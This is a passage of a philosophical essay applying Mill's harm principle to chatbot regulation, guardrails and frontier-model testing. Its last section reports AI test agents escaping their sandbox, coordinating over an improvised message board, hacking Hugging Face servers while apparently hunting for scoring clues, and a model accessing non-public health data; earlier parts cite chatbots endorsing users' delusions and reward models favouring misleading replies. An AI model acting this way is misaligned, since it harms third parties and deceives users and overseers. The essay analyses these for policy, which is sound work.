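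The officer should still warn the driver if there is time. A driver who had not heard about the bridge would probably turn round, so nobody would need to use force. But if he already knew, or if he hears the warning and still prepares to drive on, more warning won't help and the passengers are in as much danger as before.

Ten distinguishes a person's decision from its consequences. A decision can be defective because the person does not realize that the act is dangerous, as in Mill's bridge example. The coach driver's decision may have no such defect, since he is sober, has the figures, and has thought about them for longer than most people would. The officer objects because the passengers may be harmed, and the driver could not answer that objection by reasoning more carefully.

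The driver also has no authority to decide for his passengers whether saving an hour is worth a 1% chance of death. He may accept that risk for himself, as the lone traveller may, but he would also be risking the life of a passenger asleep behind him, without knowing whether she is hurrying to a funeral or would happily arrive at noon.

Other people may therefore ask whether the driver's reason for crossing is good enough, a question the officer had no right to decide for the doctor running to her patient. Sometimes the driver's reason will be good enough. If a flood will sweep the coach away in ten minutes, a bridge that holds ninety-nine times in a hundred is by far the safest place to go, and an officer who blocked it would himself be endangering the passengers. A danger to others entitles him to consider stopping the coach, but he must still compare the consequences of stopping it with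 those of letting it cross.

The driver will almost certainly hurt nobody on any single crossing. But probable harm counts for Mill too, and *J. S. Mill on Harm Prevention* points out that the law may have to prohibit a whole type of action although some instances of it are harmless. If the coach crosses every night and each crossing carries an independent 1% risk of collapse, the chance that the bridge survives a year is 0.99^365, or about 2.5%. The company will therefore very probably lose a coach within the year, even though each driver can call the risk on his own night small.

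More passengers means more is at stake, so the officer may reasonably impose more inconvenience to protect them. But the number of passengers does not change whose decision it is, and even one sleeping passenger would make the driver's answer incomplete.

### Waking the passengers

Suppose the officer wakes all the passengers. He tells them about the unsafe bridge and says that anyone who wishes may get off and wait for a second coach, which will take the other, longer road. Eleven passengers get off. The other twenty-nine understand the odds and stay on because they want to be home by breakfast.

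The officer must now let the coach go. Its crossing still affects people besides the driver, but only with what Mill calls their "free, voluntary, and undeceived consent and participation". If the officer held the coach back for the good of the twenty-nine, he would be a hard paternalist, even though he would be restraining the driver.

In his 1971 essay on paternalism, Dworkin calls interference of this kind "impure" paternalism. Unlike the neighbours of a polluting factory, the people at risk could avoid the harm if they chose, so the harm requires "the active cooperation of the victim". The twenty-nine are cooperating by staying in their seats. An hour earlier they were asleep in those seats, so they could not have been cooperating.

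The driver may object that his passengers agreed to the journey, which includes the bridge, when they bought their tickets. In a footnote, Saunders discusses whether consenting to one thing means consenting to what it brings with it. The philosopher Onora O'Neill thinks it may not, because people can agree to something under one description without agreeing to everything it causes. Saunders suggests that Mill would perhaps extend consent only to consequences the person knows about. A ticket for a night coach would then cover punctures, delays and the ordinary dangers of the road, but not a bridge that the company knows is failing and has not mentioned.

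A notice at the ticket office might have changed this. For Saunders, informed consent presumably requires only that people have, or can get, the information a reasonable and prudent person would want before deciding, rather than every relevant fact. He also thinks we may need better evidence of consent when the risk is greater. A drowsy nod would be enough for a bumpy road, but the officer should make sure that each passenger has understood the warning about the bridge.

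The offer to get off must also give passengers a reasonable alternative to staying. If it is snowing, there is no second coach and the nearest house is nine miles away, a passenger who stays aboard may only prefer a 1% risk of drowning to a larger risk of freezing. The driver cannot treat her staying as permission, because he could easily give her a better choice by taking the other road. A small child cannot give permission at all.

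A passenger who dislikes the risk can't veto the trip for everyone else once he can safely get off. The others may go without him, but their agreement doesn't cover anyone picnicking under the bridge, who has to move or agree separately.

| | Lone traveller | Driver with sleeping passengers |
|---|---|---|
| Who bears the risk | The traveller | The driver and forty passengers |
| Whose consent is missing | The traveller's, while he does not know the danger | The passengers' |
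| What a warning achieves | It lets him decide for himself | It may persuade the driver to turn back, but it cannot supply the passengers' consent |
| When the power to interfere ends | When he knows the danger and is fit to judge it | When the passengers have knowingly agreed or left the coach, or the danger to them has gone |

### Mill's own examples of danger to others

In the same chapter of *On Liberty* as the lone traveller, Mill discusses three people who endanger others, and he treats each of them differently. Readers can use these cases to think about the coach driver without stretching the lone traveller's case.

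Mill's first case is a person "evidently preparing to commit a crime". Others may stop him, however well informed he is, because he is about to harm somebody else. But "evidently" sets a high standard of proof, and the coach driver is not preparing a crime, since he hopes everyone will get home.

The second, the man with a conviction for drunken violence, is more like the driver in that he need not intend to hurt anybody when he starts drinking. Mill writes that getting drunk is "a crime against others" for a man whom drink makes violent. The penalty for getting drunk again would apply even if he fell asleep in his chair nine times out of ten, and Mill would punish him more severely if he committed another offence while drunk.

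Mill keeps the restriction narrow, though. He calls it "personal to himself", and it rests on what this man has already done, so other drinkers may go on drinking. The coach driver may have a spotless record, in which case the evidence has to come from the engineers who examined the bridge. Mill does not always require a record. In the preceding chapter, as *J. S. Mill on Harm Prevention* notes, he says that a soldier or policeman should be punished for being drunk on duty. The policeman may never have hit anyone, but people rely on him to be sober, much as the passengers rely on the driver.

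The third example concerns employers in dangerous trades. Mill allows the law to make them protect their workers because trade is "a social act", so the law can apply even to an employer who has not hurt anyone and is not planning to. A coach company is also a business, so this example permits rules for every company on the road, whereas the other two permit action only against a particular person.

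Unlike the sleeping passengers, who have not agreed to the bridge on any terms, workers have usually agreed to take the job. A miner might say that he knows the roof is badly propped and wants the extra shilling. If the law forbids the arrangement only for his own good, it looks like impure paternalism, and Mill does not explain here why it would not be. Dworkin's essay offers one answer in discussing laws that limit the working week to forty hours. Every worker may prefer that nobody works longer, yet each gains by working longer himself if the others keep to the limit. A law that makes them all comply gives effect to their own judgment. The same could be true of miners who would all like better props but cannot individually afford to refuse a badly propped pit.

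Mill also looks for restrictions that leave innocent people free. To discourage poisoning, he suggests that sellers record the buyer's name, the quantity and the stated purpose, so that a murderer would find it hard to escape detection but everyone else could still buy what they needed. He would let the authorities take away a publican's licence if the publican's "connivance or incapacity" repeatedly leads to disorder. An officer with the same outlook could have the passengers walk over a safe footbridge, if there were one nearby, and let the driver take the empty coach across by himself instead of impounding it.

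### Steamboat boilers

Steamboats presented nineteenth-century governments with a real version of the coach example. In March 1840 the US Senate Committee on Commerce reported on steamboat safety. It counted 272 known accidents in the United States, which had killed 1,921 people. Boiler explosions and collapses accounted for 103 of the accidents and 886 of the deaths. The committee estimated that the country had about a thousand registered steamboats, not counting smaller craft.

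Opponents of regulation argued that the law had no need to threaten masters, pilots and engineers, whose own lives were at stake as much as the passengers' were. The coach driver could make the same argument. It did not persuade the committee, which wrote that engineers "are familiar with danger, and become insensible to it". The same could happen to the driver. If each crossing carries a one-in-a-hundred chance of an accident, he has about a 60% chance of crossing fifty times without one, and by then he may have stopped believing the engineers who say the bridge is unsafe. The committee added that owners ran their boats through agents, who might judge their own success by the dividends, and that insurance reduced the owners' risk "without abating that of the public".

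This reply is about incentives and habits, so it would be much weaker against an unusually careful engineer. The objection from consent would still apply to him, because sincerely accepting a risk to himself does not mean the people in the cabins have accepted it.

The passengers could hardly have judged the danger for themselves. Many western boats had several boilers side by side, with their water connected. When passengers crowded to one side at a landing, the boat tilted and water ran out of the higher boilers, leaving metal flues to overheat. As the boat righted itself, the water flowed back over the hot metal and produced a sudden burst of steam. The committee warned that the gauge might show ordinary pressure until just before the explosion, so even the engineer could miss the danger.

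The U.S. Congress had passed an inspection law in 1838 that barred inspectors from having a financial interest in making engines or boilers. According to the committee, some inspectors still issued certificates without going aboard, because the master had told them that everything was in order. In effect, they took the driver's word that the bridge was safe. The committee called for compulsory, thorough inspection and penalties for false certificates.

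In August 1852 the U.S. Congress passed a much more detailed act to protect "the lives of Passengers". No steam vessel carrying passengers could get its papers until the customs collector had satisfactory evidence that it complied. Inspectors had to examine the boilers before use and at least once a year afterwards, and test them with water under pressure. High-pressure boilers had to be tested at one and a half times their permitted working pressure. Inspectors who refused a certificate had to give their reasons in writing. Inspectors could also put one safety valve out of the crew's control if they thought it necessary.

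Britain was moving in the same direction. The *Steam Navigation Act 1846* listed the prevention of accidents among its purposes. The *Steam Navigation Act 1851*, passed eight years before Mill published *On Liberty*, provided for periodic surveys of steam vessels.

A strict defender of consent might ask why the American law did not simply require each boat to display its test results. A passenger who wanted a cheap ticket on an untested boat could then have accepted the risk, and the ban was paternalist toward him. Saunders suggests a reply when he calls the law a "blunt instrument". If officials cannot tell who has really consented to a serious danger, they may have to prohibit it for everyone to protect those who have not. This plausibly applies to a crowded steamboat with children aboard and passengers joining at every landing. The reply would be much weaker for a dozen engineers who chartered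 an untested boat to see how it ran.

### One principle for both cases?

Saunders would question how deeply the traveller's case differs from the driver's. His version of the harm principle permits interference only to prevent harm that the sufferer has not consented to. Neither the sleeping passengers nor Mill's unsuspecting traveller has consented to a fall, so the officer may act in both cases on the same ground.

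Saunders illustrates this with a circle cut by two lines. One line separates actions that directly affect only the person who does them from actions that affect others. The other separates consensual from non-consensual actions. There is a bridge case for each quarter. The traveller who knows the danger affects only himself, with his own consent, and Mill's unsuspecting traveller affects only himself, without it. The driver affects his passengers, who have not consented if they are asleep but have if they woke up and chose to stay. Saunders thinks Mill's readers have paid too much attention to the first line, and that only the second marks the limit of protected liberty. On that view, the officer may interfere with the unsuspecting traveller and the driver of the sleeping passengers, but not with the other two.

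This account is attractive, and it explains why waking the passengers matters as much as warning the traveller. But Saunders concedes that the first line still marks one thing, "the need for consent from others besides the agent herself". In practice, that need changes most of what the officer has to do.

When a man risks only himself, the officer can usually treat his knowledge of the danger as consent. Saunders observes that people generally consent to the harm they knowingly do to themselves, although Feinberg thought that talk of consenting to one's own actions was only a metaphor. The traveller can therefore make his crossing permissible simply by saying that he knows about the bridge and is going anyway. Nothing a driver says about his own state of mind makes it permissible to take passengers across, so he has to ask them, let them off or take the other road.

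Stopping the driver also interferes with his liberty more than stopping Mill's traveller does. The traveller did not know that he would fall, whereas the driver knows the odds and still wants to cross, so the officer is preventing him from doing what he desires. The passengers' safety can justify that. Saunders's principle permits interference without requiring it, and leaves society to weigh the harm prevented against the liberty lost. The traveller loses almost nothing, while the driver loses at least an hour of his time and his freedom to choose his own road. Every coach company would lose more than that under a ban on the bridge.

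If the passengers are foreigners on their way to the next country, whether the officer may act for them depends on whose harm a society may prevent. Saunders (2022), in *Harm to What Others?*, distinguishes a version of Mill's principle that lets a society defend only its own members from one that lets it prevent non-consensual harm to anybody. Mill sometimes relied on the first to rule out interference, but he also supported humanitarian intervention abroad and laws against cruelty to animals, which only the second allows. On the second version, the officer may stop the coach whatever the passengers' nationality, and he still needs to wake them all before he lets it go.

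## The chatbot user who risks harm to himself

The coach driver's willingness to take the risk was not enough, because he had forty other people aboard. A man talking to a chatbot alone is usually choosing only for himself. If the conversations feed a false belief or deepen his despair, most of the harm falls on him, so he is closer to Mill's traveller than anyone else in the debate about AI.

Unlike a bridge, a chatbot may tell a user that his mistaken idea is correct. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations between the public and Claude, Anthropic's AI model. In some of them, Claude endorsed elaborate stories of persecution with emphatic words such as "CONFIRMED". It is as if the bridge's owner had hung a sign calling it safe. The user's ignorance then comes partly from the product, and the company cannot defend itself by saying that he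 chose to use it, since Mill protects only consent that is "undeceived".

### Three people with the same chatbot

Most of the relevant law concerns companion chatbots. California's Senate Bill 243 (LegiScan, *Companion chatbots*, 2025) defines these as AI systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations.

Suppose three people each spend four hours an evening with the same companion chatbot. One is a sixty-year-old widower and another is a fourteen-year-old boy. The third is a woman who has hardly slept for a week and believes her neighbours are sending her messages through the radio.

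The widower knows that he is talking to software. He has read that he may lose friends by spending long evenings with it, and he has decided that he prefers it to the bowls club. His daughter may tell him that he is making a mistake, but under Mill's principle neither she nor the state may force him to stop. Sharma and colleagues are similarly careful about deference to an AI. They object when it leaves a user with false beliefs, or with judgments or actions that do not fit his own values, but they do not treat deference as harmful in itself, since adults sometimes hand over authority willingly. This is close to Ten's requirement that interference promote a person's good as that person defines it.

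Mill's principle does not cover the boy, so adults may stop him even if he can repeat every warning word for word. But a restriction meant for his good must help him, and simply cutting him off may not. Cha, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"*, interviewed 19 social workers, therapists and other practitioners who work with vulnerable young people, and showed them invented messages from children alongside real chatbot replies. The practitioners preferred replies that explained the risks, asked for context and pointed the child towards a trusted adult. Cha and colleagues warn that a flat refusal can add another obstacle for a child who is already reluctant to seek help. The sample is small, and the practitioners judged single exchanges rather than months of conversation, but their advice fits what most parents would expect.

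The woman is in something like the state that Mill calls "excitement or absorption". She may read that the chatbot is not human, agree, and still believe that it has confirmed the radio messages. *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT* (Noshin and Sultana, 2026) examined 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from Reddit. One user described a friend, already mentally unwell, who became psychotic over several months of using ChatGPT. People chose to post these accounts, and some are second-hand, so they cannot show how often chatbots cause delusions, or whether ChatGPT caused this one. But a notice on the screen would probably not help the people they describe. Mill would let others hold the woman for longer than the widower, until she can think about the risk.

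### What California and New York require

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 in October 2025. It applies to operators, who make companion chatbot platforms available to users in California. An operator must tell users that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human. It must also have a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing suicide or self-harm content, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If the operator knows a user is a minor, it has additional duties, including reminding the user to take a break at least every three hours.

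New York requires notices even when nobody would be misled. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (Public.Law, 2025) requires operators to tell every user, adult or child, that he is not communicating with a human. They must do this when an interaction begins, though one opening notice a day is enough, and again every three hours if the interaction continues. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701* (Public.Law, 2025) requires reasonable efforts to detect suicidal talk and a referral to crisis services.

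In September 2026 Newsom signed a second California law, SB 1119, which legislators named Adam's Law after Adam Raine. Raine was a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). His parents allege in a lawsuit that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods. OpenAI publicly supported the bill. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), replaces SB 243's duties towards known minors with a much longer list.

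These duties differ in how much they restrict the user. A warning leaves him free to carry on. An interruption stops him for a time, or until somebody lifts it. A prohibition removes an option no matter how well he understands the danger.

| Duty | Law | Who is covered | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that the chatbot is artificial, if a reasonable person would be misled | SB 243 | Everyone | Warning |
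| Notice at the start and every three hours | New York | Everyone | Warning |
| Referral to a crisis service after suicidal talk | SB 243, New York | Everyone | Warning |
| Protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content | SB 243 | Everyone | Prohibition |
| Reminder every three hours to take a break | SB 243, until SB 1119 removes it | Known minors | Warning |
| Limits of one hour per session and two hours per day, which a parent may change | SB 1119 | Children | Interruption |
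| On a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, notice to a parent or a quick connection to a helpline | SB 1119 | Children | Warning |
| Measures to prevent encouragement of self-harm, romantic talk and claims to be conscious | SB 1119 | Children | Prohibition |

Some of these labels are rough. A message telling a boy to take a break counts as a warning because he can dismiss it and keep typing. A notice to his parent is also a warning, but the parent can then take the phone away. Adam's Law bars the operator from sending the notice if it would risk serious harm to the child, which is a sensible exception for a child in danger at home.

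The prohibitions also differ from one another. A rule that stops a chatbot from claiming to be conscious works like a rule against false safety signs on bridges. It removes misinformation, and a child who wants to know what he is talking to loses nothing. A rule against simulated romance removes something that a user might want even when he knows what it is. Mill would accept that rule for a child, but imposing it on the widower for his own good would be hard paternalism.

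Adults in California and New York therefore get warnings, and California also limits self-harm content. Neither state's companion law requires an operator to interrupt an adult in crisis, although Mill would allow others to restrain such an adult for longer. The sleepless woman gets the same notices as the widower, plus a crisis line's number if she mentions suicide.

Legislators may have good reason to leave it there. An officer who pulls someone off a bridge moves her away from the danger, but an operator that ends a conversation with a suicidal woman leaves her where she is, perhaps alone with whatever she was planning to do. The closest an operator can come to pulling her back may be to keep her talking while she reaches somebody who can help. Adam's Law gives operators the option of connecting a child in imminent danger to a helpline in this way, and nothing in Mill would forbid doing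 the same for an adult.

Adults may also face interruptions under Adam's Law, which lets operators choose between determining each user's age and giving everyone the protections designed for children. If an operator chooses the second option, the time limits stay on until it actually knows that the user is not a child. The widower would then be limited to two hours a day until he proved his age. This resembles the officer's holding a stranger just long enough to find out about him, provided that proving one's age is quick and the operator does not keep the documents. But age is a poor guide to judgment, since the woman with the radio could also prove her age in a minute.

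Adam's Law also seems to leave a six-month gap. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, as the National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* notes, but most of its new duties begin on July 1. The section that removes the old reminders for known minors takes effect in January. As the law is worded, neither the old reminder nor its replacement will be required of California operators in the first half of 2027, though the general notice and the crisis protocol stay in force.

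Politicians have also considered keeping children away from chatbots altogether. On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed a bill that would have barred companies from offering chatbots to minors unless they could ensure that the chatbots would not encourage self-harm or hold sexual conversations, according to CBS News' *Newsom signs new laws to protect kids from social media*. In his veto message, reproduced in a committee analysis in the California Legislature's *AB 1064*, he objected that children cannot prepare for a future full of AI if the state stops them from using it. He has since accepted a narrower ban, SB 867, which for four years forbids companies from making or selling toys containing chatbots for children under 16, according to Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws*. New York senators have introduced a bill that would forbid more features.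 Under the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), operators could not give minors a chatbot that flatters them or brings up personal matters they mentioned more than twelve hours earlier.

Adam's Law penalises operators up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $15,000 for an intentional one. A child who gets round the time limit commits no offence under it. That is consistent with Feinberg's objection to punishing people for their own protection.

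### Whether warnings inform anyone

Sewell Setzer III, a fourteen-year-old American, ended his life after spending hours talking to chatbots on Character.AI. The company already showed the message "everything Characters say is made up!" above its chats. Discourse Magazine's *Don't Let Edge Cases Define AI Rules* (2025), an opinion piece opposing bills that would require such labels, adds that Setzer knew the chatbot was not a real person and concludes that the label "did nothing". His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company. According to a press release from Senator Padilla's office, she alleges that the company used addictive design to lure her son in, and that the chatbot encouraged him to "come home" seconds before his death.

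One death cannot show how often labels work, because nobody hears about the users who read one and logged off. But the case does show a weakness in this label, which corrected a mistake that Setzer apparently had not made. The words "This is not a human" are useful to somebody who thinks the chatbot is human, but they don't warn a lonely boy about what months of such conversations might do to him. Mill's officer, by contrast, warns the traveller that the bridge is unsafe, not merely that it is a bridge. Setzer was also a child who had told the chatbot that he was thinking about suicide, so Mill would not have considered even a better warning enough.

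The opinion piece appeared in March 2025, seven months before Newsom signed SB 243, and its criticism applies far more to the notices than to the crisis protocol. After the signing, Garcia said that a companion chatbot would no longer be able to speak to a child or a vulnerable person about suicide. But SB 243 only requires operators to have a protocol for preventing such content, and the protocol may fail.

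Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, tested what chatbots do after a user declines a referral to a crisis line. They ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots from eight companies in September 2026. In each one, a simulated user first disclosed suicidal thoughts at one of three levels, from a passive wish to be dead to an intention to act. He then turned down every suggestion of outside help, up to ten times, with lines such as "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you". Then he changed the subject to medieval history.

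The chatbots referred the user to outside help in every conversation, and in 99.7% of conversations they did so in their first reply. They differed widely in how long they kept recommending it after the user refused. Claude Opus 5.5 dropped the subject almost at once, continuing through an average of 0.01 refusals, while Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through 9.94 out of a possible ten. Eight of the 17 chatbots stopped after the first refusal in at least half of their conversations. In all five pairs of consecutive versions, the newer version stopped sooner.

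These numbers don't justify ranking the chatbots. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending help but asked about the user's safety in only 0.7% of its replies after he changed the subject. The four Claude models rarely repeated the referral but asked about his safety in nearly every reply while he was refusing help. Nepal and colleagues do not claim to know how persistent a chatbot should be. They also used scripted users and tested the models without the instructions and safety layers that a consumer app may add.

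Chatbots urged the user to seek help in 8,818 replies but asked what was keeping him from it in only 173, or 2%. This is the most telling result for Mill's purposes. An officer who tells a man ten times that the bridge is unsafe, while the man keeps shaking his head, still can't tell whether the man has understood and decided or is too distressed to take anything in. He might find out by asking why the man was refusing. The chatbots also responded only modestly to the gravity of the danger. A user who announced an intention to act received, on average, 1.26 more rounds of referral than one with a passive wish to be dead, although chatbots were far more likely in his case to return to the referral after the change of subject. Feinberg's sliding standard would call for a clearer difference.

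The chatbots that gave up soonest were also the most likely to present themselves as the user's source of support, with a correlation of −0.80 across the 17 chatbots. An officer who stops warning a man about the bridge may be respecting his decision. That explanation is less plausible for a chatbot that gives up and also offers itself as the user's support.

Few chatbot conversations seem to call for anything beyond a warning, judging by Sharma and colleagues' study of real users. They used an automated tool to rate each conversation for signs that it might distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. The most common severe problem, a serious potential to distort beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. About one in 300 conversations, or roughly 5,000 in the sample of 1.5 million, showed a severely vulnerable user. The ratings mostly concern the potential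 for harm, since a transcript seldom shows what the user did next. Two of the four researchers work for Anthropic.

Users gave above-average approval to the conversations that the tool flagged as moderately or severely risky. This doesn't show that they accepted the risk, though a company might read it that way. A man can enjoy being told that his enemies are real without agreeing to be deceived, just as Mill's traveller can enjoy the view from the bridge without agreeing to fall. Some users who had sent personal messages written by Claude later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

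Neither result shows whether a reminder that "this is an AI" changes anything. Nepal and colleagues measured how chatbots behave, and observing ordinary conversations cannot separate the effect of a reminder from other differences between users. A trial could isolate that effect by showing the reminder to a random half of a large group of users and later comparing the two halves.

### What "only warned" asks for

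Such a trial would have to measure whether people understood the danger after reading the notice. On Mill's view, a drop in chatbot use is little evidence that the notice worked. Suppose 1,000 adults see a warning and 900 of them can afterwards explain the danger in their own words. If 700 of those carry on as before, the warning has still worked, because they now know the risk and have made up their minds. Suppose instead that only 100 can explain it, but 700 use the chatbot less because the pop-up annoyed them. Legislators might be pleased with this result, although few people have learned about the danger.

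When Mill says that the traveller should be "only warned", he assumes that the traveller will then know about the danger. A warning that the traveller doesn't notice or understand doesn't meet that condition. If the traveller can't hear or understand the officer, the officer has to speak up or find an interpreter, and may not use force on the ground that he has tried speaking. Similarly, if users ignore a grey line of text above the chat, the operator should first try a better warning. It might name the danger, appear when the danger is near rather than every three hours, and ask the user a question that he can't answer by clicking "OK".

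Adam's Law partly does this for children. Operators must word their disclosures so that a child can reasonably be expected to notice and understand them. By January 2028, and every two years after that, they must also test their interface on samples of children and parents. But the tests only check whether people can find and use the safety features, so a company could pass them without learning whether any child understood the risk.

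Some users will not take in any warning, however good, and the sleepless woman may be one of them. But if the widower fully understands the warning and finds it silly, it has succeeded. If lawmakers took his indifference as proof that warnings fail and capped his hours, they would have moved from soft paternalism to hard paternalism.

### The chatbot in the officer's place

The chatbot may be the only thing responding to a user in danger at two in the morning. It can warn him, ask him questions, refuse a request or end the conversation. Its developer decides in advance which of these it will do, partly by building in guardrails, which are restrictions that make an AI system refuse or limit some uses.

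In *Technology, liberty, and guardrails* (2024), the philosopher Kevin Mills (not John Stuart Mill) argues that developers should not have unlimited authority to do this. He thinks guardrails can be justified, and are sometimes obligatory, but only to prevent people from misusing a technology by accident or as a proportionate way to stop them from using it to violate other people's rights. He accepts that people will then misuse some technologies, but thinks the liberty is worth it.

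These two reasons correspond closely to the bridge and the coach. Suppose a man asks a chatbot how to combine two cleaning products for a stronger effect, unaware that the mixture gives off a poisonous gas. He doesn't want to poison himself, just as Mill's traveller doesn't want to fall into the river. A guardrail that withholds the recipe and explains the danger prevents an accident. If he were instead a chemistry teacher who knew about the gas and had the equipment to handle it, there would be no reason for the guardrail because there would be no accident to prevent. The officer likewise loses his authority to stop the traveller once the traveller knows the bridge is unsafe.

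If the same man asks for help getting into his former wife's email account, the chatbot may refuse him, as the officer may stop the coach. He may understand and accept all the risks to himself, but he can't accept any on her behalf. The refusal still has to be proportionate. A developer that blocked every question about email security would burden thousands of people who only want to protect their own accounts.

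Neither reason applies to a healthy adult who wants to walk alone across a mountain range in winter and asks for a packing list. The chatbot may warn him that people die on such trips. Once he understands that, refusing to help could only be for his own good, and it would override his own judgment.

Kevin Mills's first reason fits the suicidal user less well. Someone who asks how to end his life is not mistaken about what the answer would do, so "accidental misuse" is an odd description of his request. The drunk at the gorge raises a similar difficulty. A rule for guardrails needs an exception for children and one like Mill's for people who cannot reflect properly. Otherwise it would protect a man who confuses two bottles under the sink but not a man in despair.

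A refusal is also milder than seizing someone. The walker can still set out if a chatbot refuses to give him a packing list. The chatbot is like a shopkeeper who won't sell him boots, and Mill's principle does not oblige anyone to sell boots. That makes a single company's guardrails easier to defend than a law. The defence weakens if the few companies with the best models all refuse the same requests, because the walker then can't get comparable help elsewhere. It weakens further if the state orders them to refuse, because the state is then coercing companies to protect informed adults from themselves.

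A chatbot in this position has the most difficulty telling the users apart. An officer can smell drink and see a child's face. A chatbot may have hours of conversation to go on, but the widower, the boy and the sleepless woman could all type that it is the only one they can talk to. When one of the Reddit users whom Noshin and Sultana quote tried to correct ChatGPT's factual errors, it repeatedly sent him links to a mental health crisis line, like an officer who takes disagreement as a sign of madness.

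Even a fairly accurate detector would make this mistake often. If we assume, following Sharma and colleagues, that one in 300 conversations involves a severely vulnerable user, then 300,000 conversations would include 1,000 such users. A detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else would flag 900 vulnerable users and 5,980 others, so only about 13% of the people flagged would be severely vulnerable. (The error rates are invented, but the pattern holds whenever the condition is rare.) A developer could justify asking all 6,880 of them a gentle question, because answering it takes an ordinary user only a few seconds. The developer would need far better evidence to justify locking them out of their accounts.

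The same uncertainty helps justify a firm refusal to supply suicide methods, even to adults. A dying patient could convince a careful officer that his choice was clear-headed, but not a chatbot, which can't check his diagnosis or state of mind. After a refusal he can still speak to his doctors, whereas an answer given to the wrong person can't be taken back. But the rule does treat him as if he were in crisis, whatever he types.

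Developers often train their models on examples generated from written specifications or constitutions, as Sharma and colleagues mention. A sentence about self-endangering users in such a document is therefore like a standing order to every officer on every bridge. On Mill's principles, the order would be to state the danger clearly to competent adults and then let them decide, but to find out more about users who seem to be in crisis before accepting a refusal of help. Developers also train models on human ratings, however, and users tend to rate the riskier conversations highly. Sharma and colleagues tested a model that developers use to score replies during training, which was built to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. It sometimes gave a higher score to the reply with more potential to mislead or take over from the user. A company could therefore write Mill's rule into its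 specification and still, through the ratings, reward its chatbot for telling users that something dangerous is safe.

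## The company that trains and tests a frontier model

A developer's guardrails begin to matter once it has users, but a model can do damage earlier, while the company is still training and testing it. At that stage there is no user to warn, and the people in danger may have no connection with the company.

### The bridge argument in full

An advocate of early restrictions could argue that the government may stop a developer about to train or test a model that might cause a catastrophe, just as Mill's officer may turn back a traveller about to cross an unsafe bridge. On this argument, nobody at the company wants a catastrophe, since its engineers have families and its shareholders would lose their money. Mill says that liberty consists in doing what one desires, so stopping the company would frustrate no real desire and infringe no real liberty. A warning would be useless because the company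 is moving too fast to take it in.

A government that uses this argument can act early without accusing anyone of malice or admitting that it has taken away anyone's liberty. The premise is also plausible, since no frontier developer appears to want a disaster. But Mill's example also requires that the danger is to the traveller himself, that somebody has ascertained it, and that he does not know about it when the officer seizes him. These conditions can be checked against what happened at OpenAI in the summer of 2026.

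### Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks, some of them impossible. It ran the models as agents with some of their usual safeguards switched off to measure their full capabilities. It meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another.

METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research to investigate the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets.

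No human directed the attack. METR thinks the agents were mainly looking for clues about how the test would be scored. The agents had misjudged the scoring, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the attack did not improve their results. An advocate of the bridge argument could cite the attack as a very clear case of an outcome that nobody at the company wanted.

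Hugging Face suffered most. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face said that the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets apparently linked to ExploitGym or a similar test, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The agents also broke into an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and used someone's account on another service, which OpenAI does not name. They also got into OpenAI's own systems, where, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), they could read 956 stored secrets.

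OpenAI could accept a risk to its own systems, but Hugging Face had not agreed to any such risk. OpenAI was a Hugging Face customer, and the day after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, OpenAI contacted it to ask whether OpenAI's data had been affected, not yet knowing that its own agents were responsible. Having OpenAI as a customer did not amount to consenting to a break-in, and neither did opening the site to people who wanted to share models and data. The coach passengers had likewise bought tickets without agreeing to the risk of a failing bridge.

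OpenAI had some warning before the attack. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. In early July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI made repairs and resumed its cyber tests on July 7, the day before the events that led to the attack began. The leaders who dealt with the July outage did not know about the message board or understand what the messages between agents meant.

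OpenAI's technical report says that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI was franker in its blog post of the same day, where it wrote "should have".

Mill's traveller either knows about the bridge or does not, but people in one office of a company can know something that their colleagues in another do not. An officer with a warning for OpenAI in June would have had to work out whom to tell. Even so, OpenAI could have learned what it didn't know from records it already held. Hugging Face had no access to those records and could do nothing to prepare.

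### Third parties with nothing to withhold

On June 18, three weeks before the Hugging Face attack, an unreleased OpenAI model accessed non-public statistics from Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI learned of this in August but did not tell the Australian government until September 10, when it emailed a publicly available address, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). OpenAI says the model accessed no personal health records.

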